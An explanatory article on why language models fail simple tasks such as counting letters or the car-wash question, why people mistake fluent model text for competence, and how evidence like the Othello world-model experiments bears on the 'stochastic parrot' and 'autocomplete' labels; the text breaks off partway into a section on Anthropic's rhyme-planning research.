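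## Why do models that write well fail simple tasks?

Language models can fail simple tasks even when the question itself or common knowledge supplies everything needed to answer. These failures are more puzzling than inventing a stranger's birthday, which the model could not have learned from its training text. Models have become known for miscounting letters, failing to reverse a fact they have learned, missing a change to a familiar puzzle, and using irrelevant numbers in a word problem. Each failure has a different cause, and some have mattered less as models improved.

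### Counting letters

For years, chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's. Models process text as tokens, not letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4 receives the bare word as "str", "aw" and "berry". It receives each piece as a number that doesn't encode the spelling. To count the r's, the model has to have learned that the three pieces contain one, none and two, and then add them up. It has to learn such counts repeatedly, because versions of the word with capitals, a leading space or punctuation involve 22 different tokens.

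In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, the journalist Yank-Jacobs (2026) doubts this explanation because "strawberry" is a common word, so its tokens must be familiar to models. But a model can learn from millions of sentences that strawberries are red and go with cream and still rarely see the word spelled out, because writers assume that readers can see the letters.

Experiments mostly support the token explanation. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, how many characters a word has. Without reasoning first, the models were right on 97.7% of English words that formed a single token and 46.2% of words that took six or more. With reasoning, they were right on 100% of the first group and 75% of the second. Words with more tokens are usually longer too, which probably explains part of the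 drop. But the researchers also tested random strings of letters with the same lengths as the English words. Across all their tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a clear difference. Unfamiliarity alone would have made the random strings harder. Tokenizers cut them into shorter pieces, which leaves less spelling hidden inside each one.

Rabe and colleagues trained small models from scratch, adding each token's spelling to the numbers that represent it. Adding the spellings raised the largest model's accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%. Neither the version with spellings nor the one without could write a word backwards, and both usually wrote it forwards. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), models that read bytes, which in English means one letter at a time, scored above 99% at inserting a letter into a word, while token-based models scored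 between 17% and 32%.

Token-based models do learn something about letters. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) first found that only 2 of 16 models beat simple shortcuts at counting letters. The test was at fault, because a letter occurs three times only in long words, so the shortcuts could guess the count from a word's length. When such clues were removed, 14 of the 16 models beat the shortcuts.

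Language models also miscount when spelling is not involved. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), asked over 100 versions of language models how many times a symbol appeared in a list such as "a, a, a, a", making the list longer until the model failed. Models typically counted perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly, often guessing round numbers such as 500. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, made its first mistake at 27 items and then kept answering 60. Reasoning models used several times as many tokens for little or no gain.

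Dai and Fan conclude that models cannot follow even a simple rule indefinitely. That is true of the models as tested, but a person counting 2,000 identical letters without marking them would also lose their place. The result is less informative about a model that can write a short program to count them.

Language models in 2026 still miscount letters, though no longer in "strawberry". In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced "at long last" that it could count the r's in that word. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026), the reporter then asked GPT-5.5 how many r's are in "cranberry", and it answered two instead of three. A single try is weak evidence because a model's answers vary. TechRadar suspects a fix for particular words, but so many people have written about the r's in "strawberry" that a model could have learned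 the answer from its training text. When Opper, a company that provides access to many AI models, asked four of them about "strawberry", all answered three. Claude Fable 5 spelled out the word letter by letter and added that the question was a famous test.

### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". In their tests, GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's mother 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the mother only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often could not say who her son was.

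Pretraining explains why a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given her name. A sentence that begins with Cruise and ends with his mother's name trains the model to predict her name after his, but gives it no direct practice in predicting his name after hers. The reverse order is rare because people write about Cruise often and mention his mother in passing.

That example alone could not show whether GPT-4 had learned the fact in only one direction, because the model's training text was secret. The researchers therefore trained models further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called "Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed that work, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. But they could answer in either direction when the sentence was in the prompt, so they could make the inference but could not recall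 the fact in reverse.

These results are now old, and it is unclear how far the largest models of 2026 still show the effect. Asking about Cruise's mother is no longer a useful test, because so many articles about the reversal curse mention her. Developers can also work around the problem by including facts in both orders in the training text. A clean test would need newly invented facts, taught in only one order. People have a milder version of the same problem. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards.

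### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

Psychologists test whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs, an ability known as theory of mind. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. She should believe it contains chocolate, and by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could give that answer. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent, the model still predicted that Sam would expect chocolate, although she could see the popcorn.

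In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) call such mistakes a robustness problem, meaning that a model's performance looks adequate until a small variation in the task disrupts it. They report that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini solved many standard theory-of-mind tests but remained brittle when researchers altered the tests. Both models date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

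In 2024, Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues published the even simpler "Alice in Wonderland" question: Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister, but most models of the time often answered two. Changing the numbers could change whether a model got it right. Like the "strawberry" question, it has been public for so long that a right answer from a current model would prove little.

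Models released in 2026 got a newer question wrong. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), it began as a post on the social network Mastodon. Someone wants to wash their car, the nearest car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Four chatbots all said to walk, which would leave the car at home.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) shows how this happens by measuring the probabilities that seven open-weight models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the distance to a car wash or a coffee shop changed. Distance should decide the answer for the coffee shop, but the answer for the car wash should always be to drive, because the car has to be there. All seven models' preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both. The need to bring the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, so the models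 gave it some weight but did not treat it as a requirement. At 100 metres, six of the seven still preferred walking to the car wash in all six wordings of the question.

### Irrelevant details in word problems

Models had scored well on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, but some of the benchmark's questions might have been in their training text. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built GSM-Symbolic, which turns those problems into templates so researchers can change the names and numbers. Most models scored lower when the numbers changed, and their scores varied between versions of the same problem.

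The researchers then added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't change the correct answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185, probably because a number introduced with "but" in a school problem usually has to be subtracted. Such clauses lowered models' scores by up to 65 percentage points. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning-trained model, dropped about 17 points.

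Current models probably solve nearly all of these sums, but irrelevant numbers still mislead them on other tests. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 requests that invite a calculation but rest on something impossible, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and does not carry out the task. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight scored below 30%. The more irrelevant numbers a request contained, the less often models passed.

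Those figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues say they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses. They tested each draft on a strong model, kept those it failed and rewrote those it solved too easily.

### Jaggedness

All these failures are examples of jaggedness, or uneven ability. Toner writes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that models keep getting better but also keep failing at things that are "kind of confusing". In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of 100 trick questions on common sense, eight Claude and GPT models all solved the same ten questions every time and missed the same three every time. One category, plans that defeat their own purpose, included questions of both kinds.

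Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. They are nine researchers at Google DeepMind, who present the paper as their own opinion. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely people's scores spread. They cap the result, *z*, at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score cannot dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's *z* values across tasks. Their worked example uses a competition in mathematics and a set of visual puzzles:

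| Model | *z* in mathematics | *z* in visual puzzles | Average *z* | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model did better on both tasks, and it was less jagged because it improved more on the puzzles. A model could score 0 on the index by being equally bad at everything. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between their scores, so these numbers illustrate the method but do not establish a trend. The tasks in a longer list would have to be chosen carefully, since a list full of trick questions would make every model look jagged.

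*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) examines why models have uneven abilities, using an artificial task where the author knew exactly what the right answer required. Small neural networks saw boards with weights in five slots and had to predict the category of the next board, which depended on the total weight in slot 1 and on what had happened on earlier boards. The networks learned the part of addition that the task rewarded. After training, a simple classifier could read the total for slot 1 from a network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the totals for the other slots only 5–10% of the time.

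The network's average error was tiny, but its probabilities were wrong by about 0.25 on some specially constructed sequences. It confused categories mostly when the total in slot 1 was close to the boundary between them. Giving it exact totals reduced these mistakes but did not remove every failure.

Letter counting may be a similar case. Predicting ordinary text seldom depends on how a token is spelled, so a model may learn spelling only as well as prediction requires. Tsiokos's single-author preprint is unreviewed and covers only very small networks that never processed language, and he says larger systems still need to be tested. It shows that one kind of jaggedness can arise this way, which makes the explanation more plausible for language models without confirming it.

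### People fail easy tasks too

People get the car-wash question wrong as well. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post on Opper's website, reports that 42 of the models said "walk" on the first try. When he repeated the question ten times, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. He also had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive, which he compares with GPT-5's seven right answers out of ten. But the poll figure is the share of people who were right when asked once, while GPT-5's is how often a single model was right when asked repeatedly. Some people may also have answered without reading carefully, which can't explain why 33 models failed ten times in a row.

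People and models find different things hard. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models and five French speakers on French quiz questions. People's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. On topics the models did not know, they did little better than guessing even on beginner questions. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can work out where things would be after something in a scene moves. With real scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the human average in every category. When the movement changed which object was in front, people were right only 54% of the time, and all their mistakes described the scene as it was before the movement. People beat all the standard models on simulated scenes, but the comparison is rough because people and models answered different questions.

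"Simple" in these studies means simple for people, and Morris and colleagues agree that jaggedness is a human-centred idea. They note that people are uneven too, and call a model jagged only where its pattern of strengths differs from the human one. This is a good reason not to treat every odd mistake as proof of stupidity, but the mistakes can still do harm, because people decide what to hand over to a model partly by what they would find easy themselves.

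Some tasks remain easy for nearly everyone and very hard for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) has 85 questions about pictures, such as how many separate loops there are in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six frontier models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Three people is a small sample, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. The test came out before GPT-6 Astra. Its results concern vision, so they are weak evidence of how models handle text.

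### Missing ability or awkward input?

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks an ability or because the question hides something it needs. To find out which, researchers can change the form of the question while keeping the problem the same. For example, writing "s t r a w b e r r y" with spaces usually gives each letter its own token. If a model then counts correctly, its trouble was with spelling. Dai and Fan's test supports the same conclusion, since a model that can count 26 separate a's should be able to count three r's. When a model miscounts much longer lists in which every item is visible, counting itself is the problem.

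Competence also depends on tools. Larni and colleagues asked models to copy the part of a long text between two numbered positions, and the best result was 6.75%. A single line of code does this perfectly, so a chatbot that runs code when it should would be competent at the task even if the model inside it were not.

The car-wash failure looks more like a failure to use knowledge than a lack of it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when its instructions contained only a structured method for solving problems. When the same method was part of a longer set of instructions for a real product, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 tries with one version and 6 of 20 with another. Wu and colleagues likewise found that models usually knew the relevant fact when asked about it without the distracting task, and they call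 the problem a failure of "elicitation, not competence".

That is right about what the models know, but it takes a narrow view of competence. Somebody asking for advice does not know which fact they have overlooked, so they can't ask about it separately. Sometimes the model mentioned the problem and carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did on 44% of Wu and colleagues' requests. An adviser who knows that a photograph of money is worthless but still calculates the change is not yet competent to advise.

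## Why do people take fluent text as a sign of competence?

Someone using a chatbot has to decide which of its answers to rely on, often with only the wording to go by. When people talk, their wording is a fairly good guide. A person who talks easily about mortgages has usually arranged some or read a lot about them, because that is how people pick up the vocabulary. People can bluff, but bluffing is hard to keep up under questioning and embarrassing when it fails.

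Language models learn a subject's vocabulary in pretraining, usually well before its facts, so their mistakes are hard to spot from the wording. People still take fluent text as a sign of competence, a habit that has served them well with other people.

### The ELIZA effect

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than its behaviour justifies. It is named after ELIZA, the imitation therapist that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. He was also dismayed that some psychiatrists thought it could become a nearly automatic form of therapy. He concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal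 people.

Calling the secretary "delusional" seems too strong. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. Her case does show that someone can know how a program works and still confide in it. But ELIZA rarely stated facts, so its users could be misled about little except ELIZA itself. Language models answer questions, and their users may act on the answers.

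### Judging an answer by its wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups had multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and one had trivia questions.

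The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

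| Model and type of question | People's estimates | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 (Google), multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained much information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better than other people at judging GPT-3.5's answers in it. In both groups, people's confidence in the answers differed from the model's actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average.

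On the multiple-choice questions, most of that error was overconfidence in the models. The design probably exaggerated it, since the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect too much of it on such a set. The design less easily explains why people couldn't tell good answers from bad, although none of the groups consisted of professionals judging answers in their own field.

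In a second experiment, the researchers showed 179 other people explanations that varied in certainty (low, medium or high) and length (long, short or only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]"). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at picking out the correct ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be chance. Steyvers and colleagues think people were reading superficially and using length as a cue, much as longer peer reviews seem more persuasive even when they contain no more information.

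People did respond sensibly to the expressions of doubt. When the researchers reanalyzed only the ratings for which the stated certainty matched the model's own confidence, people's trust followed the model's accuracy more closely. They didn't test this in a working system. The closer match also didn't help people choose better answers, because those who doubted the model knew too little to correct it. Outside an experiment, they could have looked the answer up.

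It is less clear why the explanations sounded so sure when the models' probabilities indicated less certainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that people who rate answers during post-training tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. The second reason would apply even to a model not trained on human preferences.

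### Expecting one right answer to lead to another

Users also generalise from the answers they have seen to questions they have not asked. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show with an invented example how this can make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user works out that the first model can do only arithmetic and uses it for nothing else, so all its answers are right. The same user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem and trusts it with all mathematics. If the user asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, only two-thirds of its answers are right.

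To study how people generalise, the researchers asked online workers how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed the workers how a model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change the estimate, so the researchers focused on pairs that seemed likely to.

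People's views changed in a regular enough pattern that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could predict the changes fairly well after training on the survey. BERT predicted that people were more likely to revise their view after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). Difficulty seemed to matter as well. People inferred little about whether the model could do hard chemistry from a right answer to a basic question about colour, but a wrong answer made them doubt it.

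Expecting someone who answers one question correctly to answer related ones is a sensible way to judge a person, but it failed with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. The model correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar a household would spend, which raised people's confidence that it could evaluate a sum in brackets, but it got the sum wrong. It correctly tracked which player was in which position in one football puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. It correctly answered a question about what Hume took to be the basis of morality, but when given descriptions of two people, one of whom had stabbed somebody, it could not say which had done something clearly wrong.

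The paper is best known for its claim that more capable models can do worse when mistakes matter a lot. It scored eight models on how well people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, matched the models' answers. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally. But when errors counted 99 times as much, as they would for a user who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure its answer is right, GPT-4 came last.

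The gap in that second comparison is tiny, though. In a sample of 500 pairs of questions, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the top scorer, the much weaker Alpaca, scored 0.392. Because errors are weighted so heavily, the score is close to the average chance of error that people assigned to answers that turned out wrong. People gave those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them. The survey did not name the models, so nobody could adjust for GPT-4's greater ability. The ranking is weak evidence that better models mislead people more, but the scores do suggest that people were poor at predicting which answers would be wrong, for every model.

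### Consultants and a misleading case

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the same problem in professional work. They ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One assignment was to develop and market a new product. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of its subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. (MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* puts the improvement at "as much as 40%", which is well above the published average.)

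The other assignment was a brand strategy case with a spreadsheet and interview notes. The numbers pointed one way, and clues in the interviews showed that this was wrong. GPT-4 handled the numbers and missed the clues:

| Group | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompts | 60% |

The consultants were experienced, the task was close to their daily work, and most of them could solve the case unaided. Many of those who used GPT-4 accepted its analysis and got the wrong answer. The introduction to prompts, if anything, made the results worse, perhaps because it made the consultants more willing to rely on the tool.

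The experiment shows that a plausible analysis can mislead competent people, but not how often this happens, because the researchers wrote the case themselves. The result is also dated, since it comes from GPT-4. Much stronger models are now available, and they may solve the case easily.

Other studies of people at work also found uneven effects. The economist Gans (2026) notes in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that an AI assistant raised the average productivity of customer-support agents, but by very different amounts for different workers and types of problem. A trial published in 2025 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that people can misjudge the benefit even after the work is done. METR let 16 experienced programmers use AI tools on randomly chosen tasks out of 246. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24% faster and afterwards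 believed they had been 20% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer with the tools. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones.

### Gans's bridge

Gans turned the consultants' difficulty into an economic model, which he calls artificial jagged intelligence. He supposes that an AI system knows the right answers at certain points in a space of tasks and guesses in between. A user knows how good the system is on average but not where those points are. He compares the points to pylons holding up a bridge that sags dangerously where the spans are long.

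Suppose a bridge's spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. A person crossing it walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. Weighted by distance, the average span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the user can accept an average of no more than 6 metres, the 5-metre figure makes the bridge look safe to cross when it isn't.

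Gans's equations also give the value of knowing where the pylons are. The expected squared error at a distance *d* into a span of length *X* is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*, which is zero at each pylon and largest in the middle. It averages *X*/6 over the span. For the user with a 6-metre limit, relying on the system has an average payoff of 1 − *X*/6, compared with zero for doing the task some other way. The table gives the results for the bridge and for the same bridge with twice as many pylons.

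| | Spans of 2 m and 8 m | Spans of 1 m and 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Average span | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| Average span as the user experiences it | 6.8 m | 3.4 m |
| Payoff of relying on the system everywhere | −0.13 | 0.43 |
| Payoff of relying on it only on spans worth crossing | 0.13 | 0.43 |

A user who can't see the pylons should refuse to cross the first bridge, while one who can see them gains by using the short spans. Every span of the second bridge is worth crossing, so seeing the pylons doesn't help. Doubling the number of pylons has not made the bridge more even, because the user still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. A user who needed spans of 3 metres or less would be in the same position as on the first bridge.

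Fluent text makes it hard to see where a model is reliable, because its prose reads equally well whether a question is close to what the model knows or far from it. Expressions of doubt that matched the model's confidence would help, as in the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Gans also suggests having the system decline or pass on questions when it estimates a high risk of error.

The model contains no data, and its results depend heavily on the assumption that a user's tasks are spread evenly over the space, which is why so many of them fall in the long spans. Real users may ask mostly about common subjects, where the training text is dense and the spans are short, and their experience would then be better than the average suggests. According to the summary of a later version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an organisation does worse than a benchmark predicts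 when the tasks it uses most are the ones the system handles worst. Gans recommends that developers publish results for each category of task, so that organisations can weight them to match their own work.

### Learning and distrust

Users could learn from experience where a model is reliable. Gans argues that this is slow, even for a sophisticated user, when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks. The METR programmers are consistent with this, since finishing the tasks did little to correct their estimates. But the surveys by Vafa and colleagues show that people do revise their expectations, and more readily after a wrong answer. Each person saw only one answer before revising, far fewer than a regular user sees. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey over the years, because expectations may improve as people get to know the models.

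People don't accept everything they read. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and 18% of the time they chose a different answer from the model's. The model was right on 39% of those questions, compared with about half overall, so they had some reason to doubt it. But their own answers to those questions were right only 33% of the time. In every 100 answers, they corrected about six of the model's mistakes and replaced about seven correct answers with wrong ones.

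## Are language models only parrots or autocomplete?

Skeptics often call language models "autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots". The first label compares a chatbot to the word suggestions on a phone keyboard. The second compares it to a parrot that repeats language at random, since "stochastic" means governed by chance. Either label would explain why a system writes well and still gets things wrong, but each combines several claims, some with much better evidence than others.

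### The octopus on the cable

The parrot argument is older than its name. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post about the dispute, traces it to a long Twitter discussion in 2018, after which the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller set out their side in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. The paper describes two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

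While A and the octopus chat about their day, A doesn't notice that the octopus is replying in B's place, because small talk only has to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in reply to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't connect these words with actual sticks or bears, so it can't help.

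Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation *M* that pairs each expression *e* with the intentions *i* that people use it to convey, and these intentions concern things outside language. Understanding means working out *i* from *e*. A system trained only on expressions therefore lacks half of every pair. In one of their examples, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. Nobody would expect that model to execute a program.

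Bender and Koller also put GPT-2, then a recent OpenAI model, in the octopus's position. One of its replies to the plea about the bear was "You're not going to get away with this!" Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten, five and, in one case, no number. They argued that no model trained purely on text prediction could do such sums.

### What else the parrot paper argued

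Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely the forms are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that readers find the result coherent because people automatically imagine an author with beliefs and intentions behind any text in a language they speak.

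That passage is a small part of the paper, which is mostly about the drawbacks of building ever larger models. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It also argues that the people who suffer most from climate change seldom benefit from such models, since nobody was building them for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives.

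It also argues that a huge amount of text is not necessarily representative. GPT-2's developers collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filters can make this worse. One large dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, which probably removed a lot of writing by gay and transgender people. The paper recommends that developers collect only as much text as they can document.

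"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns that fluency can be dangerous. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". A clumsier translation might have alerted its readers, and the paper argues that longer fluent passages would hide such errors better.

Few of these arguments depend on whether models understand anything. A model that understood every word could still use too much electricity or repeat the prejudices of its training text. But the phrase became much better known than the arguments, partly because of a dispute at Google, where Timnit Gebru co-led the AI ethics team. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She refused to do either without further discussion, and in December 2020 the company told her it accepted her resignation. Science for the People's *Stochastic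 Parrots* says she was fired nine days before the conference accepted the paper. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, is listed as an author under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u".

### Five claims in one label

Someone who calls a language model a parrot or autocomplete may mean any of these:

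1. Language models train by predicting text.
2. They therefore learn only the form of language.
3. Form alone cannot give meaning.
4. What they write recombines pieces of their training text.
5. They therefore cannot solve problems that are new.

Bender and her co-authors argued for all of these except the one about new problems. Other people usually draw that conclusion, although the examples of the bear and the sums come close to it.

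Language models learn by prediction during pretraining. The journalist Kelsey Piper has objected that this description leaves out post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions and favours accurate answers. Models do produce their output one token at a time, as "autocomplete" suggests, but this doesn't show that they think only one token ahead, just as people who type one letter at a time can think beyond the next letter.

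The training method alone does not show what a model has learned. In pretraining, developers score a model on how well it predicts text, and a model can reach a good score in different ways. Suppose a training text contains "48,217 plus 35,906 is 84,123". A model can improve its score by memorising this sum, by learning roughly how long such answers are, or by learning to add. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so memorising will rarely help with the next sum, and a model that can add will predict better. Finding out whether a given model has learned to add requires examining that model.

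In the "stochastic parrots" paper, Bender and colleagues wrote that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world" or of the reader's state of mind. They reasoned that it couldn't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That may be a reason to doubt that the model represents its reader, but it is hardly a reason to think that the model represents nothing of the world its text describes. Researchers have since tested directly whether models represent that world.

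### A network that learned a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Telling which moves are legal therefore requires working out the current state of the board.

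The network was trained only to predict the next token in games written as lists of squares, with one token per move. It was never shown a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it picked an illegal move 0.01% of the time in games that were new to it. To check that it wasn't repeating memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy picked illegal moves 0.02% of the time on sequences it could not have seen.

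Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network, using probes, the small classifiers that other researchers have used to look for grammar. A probe takes the network's internal numbers partway through a game and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. A linear probe only weighs and adds up these numbers, while a two-layer probe can combine them in more complicated ways.

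| | Untrained network | Trained on about 112,000 championship games | Trained on 20 million random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves picked | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares wrong, best linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Squares wrong, best two-layer probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control, because a powerful probe might work out the board for itself from the list of moves. The probe couldn't do so with the untrained network, which suggests that the other two networks learned to represent the board during training.

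But a network might contain this information without using it. The researchers therefore paused the network partway through a game and changed its internal numbers until the probe showed a slightly different board, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. The list of moves stayed the same. If the network's predictions depend on its representation of the board, they should now fit the altered board, and they did. In 1,000 cases, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed, while the original predictions averaged 2.68 when scored against the altered boards. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Combining pieces of old games would not give the right moves for such boards.

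Later work supports the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and found a linear representation of the board that the first study had missed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

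Othello is an easy case, though, because its rules are few and have no exceptions, every training game obeys them, and the list of moves fully determines the board. Text about the world is full of gaps, mistakes and lies. The experiment refutes the general argument that a system trained to predict sequences can learn only their surface patterns. Showing how much of the world a chatbot represents, and how accurately, requires separate evidence.

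### Planning a rhyme

The autocomplete label suggests a system that considers only the next word. Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested this with rhyming couplets in 2025. Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with a line about hunger "like a starving rabbit". They had guessed that the model improvised most of the line and found a rhyme at the end.

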